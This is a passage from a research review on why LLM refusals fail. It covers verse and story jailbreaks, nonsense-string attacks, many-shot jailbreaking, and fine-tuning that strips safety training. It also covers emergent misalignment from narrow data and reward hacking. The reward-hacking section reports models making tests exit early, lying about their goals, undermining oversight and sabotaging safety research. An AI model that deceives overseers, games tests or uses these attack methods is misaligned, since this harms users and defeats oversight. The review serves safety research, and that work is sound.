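Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, found that 25 models gave unsafe answers to 8% of harmful requests in prose and 43% of the same requests in verse. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for Anthropic's models to 62 for DeepSeek's. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) reports that stories also weakened refusals across 26 models. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, raised the rate of unsafe answers from 3.84% to 55.75% across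 31 leading models by rewriting requests in several styles drawn from the humanities.

These studies come from one research group, so independent confirmation would be valuable. In the verse study, language models did most of the grading and people checked a 5% sample. Bisconti and colleagues note that model graders tend to call too many answers unsafe, but they consider their own grading conservative and their figures probably too low. Even a large grading error probably wouldn't explain a fivefold increase, since the same graders judged the prose and the verse.

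The average fits the view that training taught many models to refuse requests that resemble their training data. The models can still interpret and answer a request recast as verse, so their abilities transfer to verse better than their refusals do. But results vary widely between companies, which shows that this gap is not a fixed property of language models. Anthropic's models gave unsafe answers to 5% of the requests in verse, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better in verse than in prose.

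A model might answer harmful requests written in verse because it does not detect the verse, or because it detects the verse but still does not refuse. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of one open model, Qwen3-14B, to find out which. The model gave unsafe answers to 10% of harmful requests in prose and 47% in verse. The team recorded its attention, which is how strongly each new word of an answer draws on each word of the prompt. They summarised each case in 72 numbers, one for each combination of three stages of the answer, four groups of network layers, and six kinds of words in the prompt.

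Simple classifiers using these numbers distinguished verse from prose almost perfectly. Within either form, they predicted whether the answer would be unsafe much less accurately, though still better than chance. No single poetic device, such as rhyme, accounted for the failures. The team concluded that the model recognises verse, but that how it processes verse is largely independent of how it detects harm.

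The first half of that conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the classifiers may have partly detected length. The verse prompts were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose, and a longer prompt spreads attention over more words. The second half may not hold because the 72 numbers could omit important signals. For each word, the team kept only the strongest signal from the 40 attention heads, the parallel units that direct attention in each layer. Earlier work cited in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* found that a few heads are responsible for much of a model's safe behaviour, and keeping only the strongest signal could easily lose theirs.

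The results do not fit well with the two-level picture of genres and characters. Poetry does not have unusually many villains, so a shift towards poetry should not produce many villainous characters. A simpler explanation is that the assistant's refusals are partly tied to genre, and that some developers have trained them over a wider range of genres than others.

### Strings that fit no character

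In 2023, Zou and colleagues used an automated search to find strings of near-nonsense that made open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, comply with harmful requests. Under the persona account, a string should raise the odds of a bad character only if bad characters are likelier than others to write it or respond to it. There is no obvious reason to think this is true of near-nonsense, so the account does not easily explain why these strings work.

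Marks and colleagues at Anthropic accept that this seems to conflict with the persona view. They think such a string exploits a fault in the network and corrupts its portrayal of the Assistant, much as getting an author drunk might change how a character acts. They doubt that the model takes the string as a sign of a more compliant Assistant. The string affects the opening words of the answer. Once those words are compliant, the model infers that the Assistant is complying and continues accordingly.

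The second part of this explanation is testable because it predicts that a compliant opening will have much the same effect however it arises. The first part is harder to test, because if every response that fits no plausible character counts as a fault in the portrayal, no such response can be evidence against the persona account.

Anil and colleagues found indirect evidence that these strings work differently from examples. One string greatly increased the probability of a harmful answer in a prompt without examples, but had a much smaller effect in a long prompt. If strings and examples both simply added evidence for the same bad character, the string should have shifted the log odds by the same amount in both prompts. However, the team suspected that the effect shrank because the string works only at a certain position in the text.

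The meaningless strings do not contradict the theorem, but they cast doubt on its assumption that the model is an exact mixture of characters, because text that no recognisable character would write would barely affect such a mixture. They also make the worst-case standard harder to meet, because a meaningless string could still make the model misbehave after a developer had removed every bad character from the mixture.

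### What the model resists and what its surroundings block

A company can protect an assistant by training the model, by changing the text the model receives, or by running a separate classifier that blocks dangerous prompts or answers. An outsider who sees a refusal often cannot tell which of these produced it.

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a post about a paper by Anil and colleagues, reports that fine-tuning only delayed the jailbreak, and that screening and modifying prompts before they reached the model worked better. In the most successful case, the attack success rate fell from 61% to 2%. The paper attributes this drop to warning text placed before and after a prompt with 205 harmful examples. Placing examples of refusals before the same prompt lowered the rate only to 54%.

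The mixture formula easily explains the second result, because a limited number of refusals is little evidence against 205 bad answers. The warning's effect is harder to explain this way, because the warning is also just text. It may change the apparent genre, so that the model treats the examples as suspect material rather than as a record of how this assistant behaves. If so, the readers who argued in 2023 that context can determine the genre were right about this case. Anil and colleagues did not measure how much the warning reduces the model's usefulness, and they tested it against an attack that was not designed to evade it.

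A separate classifier can block harmful answers without changing the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hostile prompt gets a harmful answer half the time and the filter catches 98% of those answers. The product then fails in 1% of cases, though the model still fails in 50%. The model's training and the filter may also share a weakness. If rewriting a request in verse lowers the filter's catch rate to 60%, the product fails in 20% of cases.

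This complicates comparisons between companies. Bisconti and colleagues queried each model with its provider's default safety settings, so their figures for closed models may reflect filters as well as training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is more informative about training, because its weights are public and its refusals do not depend on a filter that only OpenAI can run. Its rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.8% for prompts in prose to 8.9% for prompts in verse, where the closed GPT-5's rate was 6.1%. Training alone can therefore probably produce most of the resistance that the better closed models showed in that test. It does not always do so, since the smaller gpt-oss-20b reached 23%.

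Figures that Galisai and colleagues published in April 2026 suggest that many leading models of the time came close to good behaviour when a harmful request was plainly worded, but fell far short when it was not. Anyone running a model with public weights can omit the filters and added warnings, leaving only what training put into the weights.

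## 2023 to 2026: what further fine-tuning removes

Anyone who has a model's weights can train them further. Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, which lets customers train a model whose weights stay private. A model meets the tamper standard if its good behaviour survives further training, both when the new data has nothing to do with safety and when someone is trying to remove the refusals.

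### Harmless data

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat with 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the table counts only answers that received the worst grade. They then fine-tuned the models for one pass through Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, and tested them again.

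| Model | New data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Mixing 250 examples of refusals into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's final rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but 1,000 examples did no better.

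Deliberate tampering had a much larger effect. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 91.8%, on requests that were not among the examples. Fine-tuning on a few harmless conversations in which the assistant had a new, wholly obedient identity raised it from 0% to 87.3%. The original model still refused when a prompt described this identity, so training installed a character that the prompt could not. But the same conversations taught the model to open its answers with words of agreement, and later work suggests that the opening words matter a great deal.

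### Why the opening words matter

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and of Google's Gemma-7B. They took a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful requests and fed it to both versions one token at a time. At each position t they calculated

D(π_chat(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), π_base(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

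where x is the request, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ is the harmful answer so far, and D is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer is under way, then, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, but to only 2% when the team made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". When the team supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat version's rate of harmful answers rose from almost nothing to 42%. With 40 tokens, it rose to 57%. This supports the view of Marks and colleagues that a compliant opening leads to a compliant answer, regardless of what produced the opening.

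Suppose, with invented numbers, that training makes a harmful answer a million times rarer. If it does this only by lowering the probability of the first token, anything that restores that token's original probability also restores the answer's. If it instead halves the probability of each of the first 20 tokens, also a factor of about a million, restoring the first five leaves the answer about 33,000 times rarer than in the base model.

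The team attributes the shallow pattern to training that rarely covers harmful openings. People who write example answers do not start to help with a crime and then refuse. In RLHF, the model is scored on its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely trained to recover from one.

This weakness comes from how models are trained in practice, not from reweighting itself. The ideal RLHF formula also applies after a bad opening. If the reward model scores a late refusal 10 points above a completed harmful answer and β = 1, the odds of the late refusal relative to the harmful answer rise about 22,000-fold. An ideally trained model would therefore recover from bad openings much more often than the base model.

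A model whose refusals are shallow can also still register harm internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity separates harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer gets longer. The separation is strong at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, when researchers insert it, and much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer.

### How fine-tuning reaches those words

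Fine-tuning changes a model most where its predictions are worst. A chat model gives the opening tokens of a harmful answer very low probabilities, so fine-tuning on harmful examples changes its predictions most at those tokens. In the 2024 experiments, six updates raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Harmless data can have a similar effect by accident. Chat models have learned to begin ordinary answers with stock phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in a summarization dataset start directly with the summary. Qi and colleagues suspect that the large updates needed to unlearn the stock phrases also disrupt the openings of refusals. In one run on summaries of conversations, the rate of harmful answers reached 22.1% after ten updates and had risen only to 25.5% after more than 600.

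The team also trained a model to refuse partway through an answer. They wrote 256 examples in which the answer to a harmful request starts with up to 100 harmful tokens and then switches to a refusal, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these together with ordinary instructions. The new version differed from the base model at later tokens too. When the team started its answers with five harmful tokens, the rate of harmful answers fell from 42% to 3%, and with 40 it fell from 57% to 4.5%. The new version won 49.5% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model on general helpfulness, down from 51.8%.

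The table compares this with two changes to the later fine-tuning. One gradually increases the updates to full size over the first ten steps. The other penalizes changes to the model's predictions, strongly for the first five tokens of each answer and weakly for the rest.

| Protection for Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful answers after training on summaries | Harmful answers after training on harmful examples |
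|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 88.9% |
| Gradual start | 3.8% | 89.4% |
| Earlier training on late refusals | 2.1% | 55.2% |
| Penalty on early changes, with a gradual start | 3.2% | 4.6% |

A few oversized updates caused most of the accidental damage in this case. An ordinary precaution prevented it without making the summaries worse, but did not help against harmful data. Late refusals helped against both, though the tampered model still complied more than half the time.

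The penalty was the most effective protection. It reduced performance on summaries only slightly, but accuracy on maths problems was 37.4% with the penalty and 41.7% without it. When the team made the penalty weak for every token, the rate after harmful training rose back to 86.2%, which supports their view that the early tokens are decisive. A company that sells fine-tuning can impose such a penalty on its customers, but someone training downloaded weights can leave it out.

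*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) made refusals deeper by training in stages. Its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0 at positions 20 to 100, averaged over three models. Deeper refusals made the models more resistant to harmful openings, but the results from 2024 suggest that they would only partly protect against deliberate retraining.

### Whether models return to their pretraining

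In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed a more general reason why alignment is fragile. A model sees far more text in pretraining than in post-training, so they argue that any further disturbance pushes it back towards the pretraining distribution, much as a spring returns to its original length.

Their theorem treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so better prediction means better compression. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data, and D₃ a still smaller set of new data. Let γᵢ be the average number of bits that the model needs per symbol of Dᵢ. The theorem concerns the normalised rate log M − γᵢ, where M is the number of different texts the model can distinguish. As D₃ grows,

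change in the rate for D₂ ≈ constant · (|D₁| / |D₂|) · change in the rate for D₁

If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, compression of the alignment data changes about 10,000 times as fast as compression of the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more.

The assumptions differ greatly from actual fine-tuning. Under them, the model learns from all three datasets together, so the order of training has no effect, whereas in practice the new data comes last. The datasets are also assumed to be independent, but someone removing refusals uses data that directly contradicts the alignment data.

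Another problem is that both normalised rates in the theorem rise as D₃ grows, which Ji and colleagues interpret as a loss of performance. By the paper's formula, however, a higher rate means fewer bits and so better prediction. The theorem therefore supports, at most, the claim that the smaller dataset is more sensitive to new data, and the evidence for a return to pretraining comes from the experiments.

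In one experiment, researchers saved copies of three Llama models at three stages of fine-tuning. They trained later copies on answers written by earlier ones, and earlier copies on answers written by later ones. Training a later copy back toward an earlier one gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the lower loss could also mean that the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers.

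In the more striking experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. The good examples were positive film reviews in one version and safe answers in the other. Models that had seen more good examples started out better, but they got worse faster and ended up worse than models that had seen fewer. The decline slowed after the initial drop. They think the models were by then close to the pretraining distribution and resisted further change.

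The effect grew with scale. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones fell faster at first and more slowly later. The same happened with more pretraining, in versions of the small model TinyLlama trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. If this holds generally, more capable models will be easier to return to their earlier behavior. But larger models may simply learn faster from any examples, including bad ones.

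A control experiment in the appendix makes the paper's title look too strong. When the team trained models on negative film reviews first and positive ones second, the models reversed just as readily, and larger models again reversed more readily. So the effect is not specific to alignment, and a model that fine-tuning has made worse should also be easy to improve. The experiments also do not clearly separate a return to pretrained behaviour from learning from the most recent examples, because the second set of examples taught the behaviour that the team then measured.

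### Cost as the measure

Safety training is easy to reverse, which fits the view that fine-tuning mainly reweights what is already in the model. A hundred examples cannot teach a model everything it needs to answer harmful requests on many subjects. The model must have kept that knowledge through safety training, and the new examples only made it more likely to use what it had kept. Much longer fine-tuning can damage such knowledge, as it did in the toy networks of Arora and colleagues.

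Reversal alone proves little, however, because a large network can learn almost any data. Enough further training will remove any behaviour, including one that was in the model from the start, so no model whose weights can still change meets the tamper standard unless the attacker is limited in some way. It is more useful to measure how many examples and how much computing it takes to remove the good behaviour, and how much of the model's ability is lost in the process. If the harmful behaviour is only suppressed, bringing it back should take far fewer examples and far less computing than teaching it to a model that never had it.

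In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) assumed that an attacker might fine-tune for 500 steps but would not use a large fraction of the computing power needed for pretraining, since anyone with that much could train their own unprotected model.

Their method, called TAR, simulates the attack during training. It fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, measures how unsafe the copy becomes, and adjusts the original so that the next simulated attack will do less damage. A separate term in the objective preserves the model's other abilities. To keep attackers from recovering dangerous knowledge, the team first rewarded the model for making the attacker's training loss high, but the model learned to raise the loss only for the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. The team eventually rewarded the model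 for being as uncertain as possible about the dangerous material, which held the simulated attacker back throughout the attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 kinds of attack and reported that it resisted hundreds of fine-tuning steps while preserving benign abilities. Such claims need outside testing because the designers of a defence choose which attacks to try. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but independent testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

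### Independent tests

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 models with public weights, including Alibaba's Qwen3 family from 2025 and five protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each attack, they searched for the settings that did the most harm without lowering the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by more than 10%. They graded each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it complied.

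Every model scored above 0.74 after the worst attack. Unprotected models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but in a smaller trial Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, so size gave no protection. Fine-tuning on harmless data still weakened refusals. The team picked the most damaging settings for this test too, so the result does not show how often ordinary users would run into the problem.

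Post-training made little difference to how harmful a model could become after tampering. Qwen3-4B's harmfulness score averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base version. In the Llama family, the instruction-tuned models usually scored higher than the base models, apparently because they gave better answers once they complied. If post-training had erased harmful behaviour, the tampered instruction-tuned models should have been clearly safer than the tampered base models.

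TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the unprotected model. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on the test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 0.45 for the original. Failure to follow the required answer format explained 8 percentage points of the drop, and the rest came from wrong answers. This drop is hard to reconcile with the claim that TAR preserves benign abilities, although Tamirisa and colleagues used different tests. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves, it lowered the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on two others.

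All of these defences protect refusals. The tests measured compliance with harmful requests, not the wider change of character known as emergent misalignment. They also did not cover models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the pretraining data.

Defences did better against a weaker attacker. The team limited the attack to 64 steps on data of which at most 2% was harmful, and tuned two of the defences against it. One of them, Booster, cut the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. At full strength, the same attack produced a score of at least 0.82 against every setting of both defences. These defences could help a company that screens its customers' data and limits how long they train, but someone who has downloaded the weights can use more harmful data and train for longer.

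## 2025: narrow training changes the whole character

Retraining can make an assistant comply with harmful requests. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that it can also make an assistant respond harmfully to harmless requests. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, and the model began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

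### Insecure code and its controls

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and tests it further. In the training examples, a user asks for help with a Python program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole that the user did not request and the assistant does not mention. After training, the researchers asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what its one wish would be. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. The coherence score was included so that gibberish would not be counted as misaligned.

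GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 65% when the researchers reworded the prompts to resemble coding tasks, so even in the first experiment the new behaviour depended partly on context.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security course. Neither control made the models broadly misaligned. Since the second control contained the same insecure code, the code cannot have caused the change by itself.

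### Replications and doubts

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that it was not specific to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write wrong answers to them. Training on the wrong answers from any one field made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

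The team also found the effect with reinforcement learning. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for giving inaccurate answers. The model became misaligned even though the reward was a single number, which gave it no examples of bad answers to copy.

Researchers have since found the effect in many open-weight models. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues produced it in models with as few as half a billion parameters, and that a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8% for models trained on bad medical advice, 34.5% for bad financial advice and 27.3% for bad sports advice.

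Such figures are hard to compare. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 50 for alignment. *Position* (2026) sets the limit at 30, so an answer that scores 40 counts as misaligned in the first study but not in the second. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open-weight models with 13 training datasets and found that models with similar overall misalignment rates can misbehave in very different ways.

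*Position* also questions whether training data has to be bad to cause misalignment. Models trained on unusual aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time, and models trained on scatological preferences 4.5%. Another team had reported a rate of 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code. The lower rates in this literature could therefore come from almost any odd training data, though that explanation is less convincing for rates of 20% or 30%.

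*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found that seemingly minor changes to the training data caused large changes in behaviour. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, broad misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice in the training data was wrong, but about three-quarters of the code had to be insecure to produce it.

Newer and larger models can also be affected. Owain Evans, whose group discovered the effect, said in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that researchers don't understand well how it varies with a model's strength. He added that a stronger model can do more harm once it is misaligned, because it is better at deception. Most of the detailed evidence comes from GPT-4o, its 2025 successor GPT-4.1 and open-weight models, so the rates in current leading models could be quite different.

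### What sort of character would write this

Marks and colleagues explain the effect by asking what sort of character would give the answer in a training example. Someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is less likely to be a competent, ethical assistant and more likely to be malicious. Training on such answers makes the Assistant more like that person, who would also give bad advice about money and medicine.

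The mixture formula shows how the user's request can prevent this inference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest assistant would leave an unmentioned security hole in one answer in 1,000, and a malicious one in one answer in two. Each training example with such a hole multiplies the odds on the malicious character by 500, so two examples raise them from 1 in 100,000 to 2.5 to 1. But if the user has asked for insecure code to show to a class, both characters would supply it, so the odds stay the same however many examples there are.

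Taken literally, this calculation leaves the honest assistant with almost no weight after 6,000 examples, yet GPT-4o still answered most of the questions acceptably. One reason may be that a malicious character does not give a malicious answer to every question. The training data also fit a narrower character, who writes bad code but is otherwise decent. The malicious and narrower characters write the same text in training, as Nardo's impostor and the honest character he imitates do, so the outcome depends on how likely each was beforehand.

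Evans thinks the narrow character is less likely from the start because a generally bad person is more familiar. He told Qureshi that an assistant who is malicious about Python and ethical about everything else would have a very weird personality, of a kind that does not appear in the pretraining data.

A later experiment by Betley and colleagues gives the persona account its best support. They trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Each of the 90 answers is harmless, and Hitler's name does not appear in the data. All 90 questions included the same unusual formatting instruction. When later prompts included it, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, as Dubiński and colleagues report, and 11% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. Evans says it talked about expanding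 Germany's territory, which was not in the training data. Little connects a taste for Wagner with a wish to conquer Europe except Hitler himself, so it is difficult to explain this result without some representation of a person.

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues looked for such a representation inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data because they thought the important features form during pretraining.

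They then compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after training on bad data. They took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and added each in turn to the original model's internal activity to see whether it caused misalignment. Ten had a strong effect. They limited how strongly they added each feature so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent.

The strongest of the ten features, which the team named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona. Adding it to GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. In the main comparison, the change in its activity separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones. When only 5% of the training data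 was bad, the feature was already more active, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

The reasoning of the retrained o3-mini models supports the same conclusion. The original model often mentioned its role as ChatGPT. After the team rewarded it for bad answers, it sometimes said it had a "bad boy persona" or referred to characters from well-known jailbreaks.

Several of the other nine features correspond to sarcasm, and the rest include one for conflict in fan fiction and one for scathing reviews. Many of them describe a whole passage, and could represent its genre as easily as its speaker. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not to more factual errors, while a feature for satire did cause factual errors. Together, the features look more like a mixture of several bad or unserious speakers than the single hidden opposite of the Assistant that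 we would expect from Nardo's argument about flipped signs.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in a misaligned model brought it nearly back to normal. The team also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. They did not retrain a model without those stories, so the search does not prove that the stories created the features.

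A small amount of good data reversed the damage in GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues took the model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 examples, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%, which came from one ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice, though unrelated to code, reduced the score to 0.5%. The quick recovery fits better with a change in the relative weight of characters the model already had than with the creation of a new one, which would probably take longer to remove.

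This evidence has limits too. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour were still slightly above their original level when the retraining ended. *An Emergent Mirage* reports that realignment in its experiments also seemed almost immediate at first, largely because the good and bad examples had answers of different lengths. When the lengths were matched, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

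### Whether a broad change is easier to learn

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Soligo and colleagues offer an explanation that does not involve characters. They argue that general misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. If so, training would produce general misalignment by default, because it is the easiest change that fits the data.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for a model that fitted the bad data just as well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example. Such a model may still exist, since they tried only some of the possible schedules, but ordinary training does not seem to produce one easily.

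Evans argues that the broad solution is easier to learn because the pretraining data contains many generally bad people and few narrowly bad ones. This explanation is a version of the persona account. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* instead examines whether misalignment spreads because the base model represents the training data and other tasks similarly. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this, because the internal changes on training prompts and test prompts were more alike when the model had represented the two sets similarly. The original result also fits, since misalignment was much more common when the questions resembled coding tasks. But similarity between tasks does not easily explain why an answer about a favourite composer should affect one about territory, unless the tasks are similar in that the same kind of person would give both answers.

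*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) treats the effect as an erosion of the model's earlier alignment. If so, a model without safety training should have less alignment to erode. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it already scored 7% on their misalignment test because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. After fine-tuning on wrong answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as the safety-trained version, so erosion of refusals cannot be the main cause. Safety training did seem to help in the reinforcement learning experiments, where models without it became considerably more misaligned.

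### From cheating on code to sabotage

A company is unlikely to train an assistant on insecure code deliberately, but it may accidentally reward cheating. If a coding task counts as solved whenever its tests pass, a model can earn the reward by making the test program exit before running any checks. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a model that had learned such tricks during reinforcement learning on the kind of tasks used to train Claude.

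The model's misconduct spread beyond cheating. Evans describes cases in which a user asked the model about its goals. The model reasoned that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then told the user that its goal was to be a helpful and harmless assistant. When the researchers had it help with actual safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI saw a milder version of this. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks scored 0% on their main misalignment test but became more likely to deceive and to undermine oversight. Its toxic persona feature was also more active.

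Dubiński and colleagues summarise several remedies that the Anthropic team tried. One was RLHF on ordinary conversations, which removed the misalignment from tests that resembled conversations. But up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task with tools, so a developer who tested only the chatbot would have missed it.

Stating in the training prompts that the tricks were acceptable worked better. The model still learned to cheat, but the spread to other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. This also helps explain the earlier finding that strict prohibitions made the model worse. If a model is rewarded for cheating after being told not to, it learns to act like someone who disobeys, whereas a model with permission is only doing what it was told.

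### Inoculation prompting

This remedy is called inoculation prompting. Two groups, Tan and colleagues and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, developed it at the same time (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025). The developer starts with training examples that teach something useful along with something unwanted, and adds a request for the unwanted part to each prompt, leaving the answers unchanged. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the altered examples and removes the request when people use the model.

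Tan and colleagues showed this with maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on them in the ordinary way also answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals. When the training prompts included the sentence "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered later questions in English, often still in capitals. When the sentence was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish in normal type.

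They explain the result by how surprising the answers are. Suppose a model would answer in Spanish once in 1,000 times, and training raises this to 99%. The log odds of a Spanish answer have to rise by 11.5. If the added sentence has already raised the probability to 50%, they have to rise by only 4.6, and only for prompts that contain the sentence. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general.

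The same method, using the added sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant," nearly eliminated emergent misalignment from three datasets, including the insecure code. Without that sentence in the prompt, the trained models still wrote insecure code but rarely gave misaligned answers to other questions. So training can produce a narrow change if the context supplies another explanation for the bad behaviour.

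The prompt had to describe the behaviour. A meaningless string did not prevent misalignment, and neither did a prompt that resembled an effective one but did not mention the flaw in the code. So the benefit probably does not come only from using different prompts in training and testing, although *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites later work that attributes part of the benefit to having any fixed prompt during training.

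Wichers and colleagues tried the method on four other kinds of flawed data.

| Flaw in the training answers | Request added during training | Behaviour without the request |
|---|---|---|
| Code passes the visible test and fails others | Write code that works only for this test | More correct solutions and less cheating than after ordinary training |
| Restaurant reviews that mention ambience always get high ratings | Rate reviews about ambience higher | The best wording recovered most of the lost accuracy |
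| The assistant always agrees with the user's solution to a maths problem | Behave as if the solution is correct | Less agreement with wrong solutions, usually with slightly lower accuracy |
| Persuasive but abusive replies on Reddit | Write a very mean reply | Less abusive and slightly more persuasive |

In the coding experiment, every training answer was a cheat, yet with two of the four wordings, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. Wichers and colleagues think it learned proper syntax and how to follow instructions from these answers without learning to cheat.

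They also found a way to choose the wording in advance. Requests that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally gave better protection when used in training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, the base model followed none of the requests, so the method could not rank them. In the maths experiment, changing a single word in one request, from "behave" to "respond", made the protection much weaker.

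These experiments are the strongest evidence from training that context matters, because the answers are the same with and without the request. The apparent situation determines what the model learns about its own character. In 2023, the readers who argued about genre had only anecdotes to show that the apparent situation determines which characters a model draws on.

Reinforcement learning results outside Anthropic are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time while the prompt contained a hint about the loophole, and almost never once the hint was removed. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found only partial and inconsistent protection, with cheating rates between 23% and 45% depending on the prompt, compared with 49.8% under the training prompt without protection.

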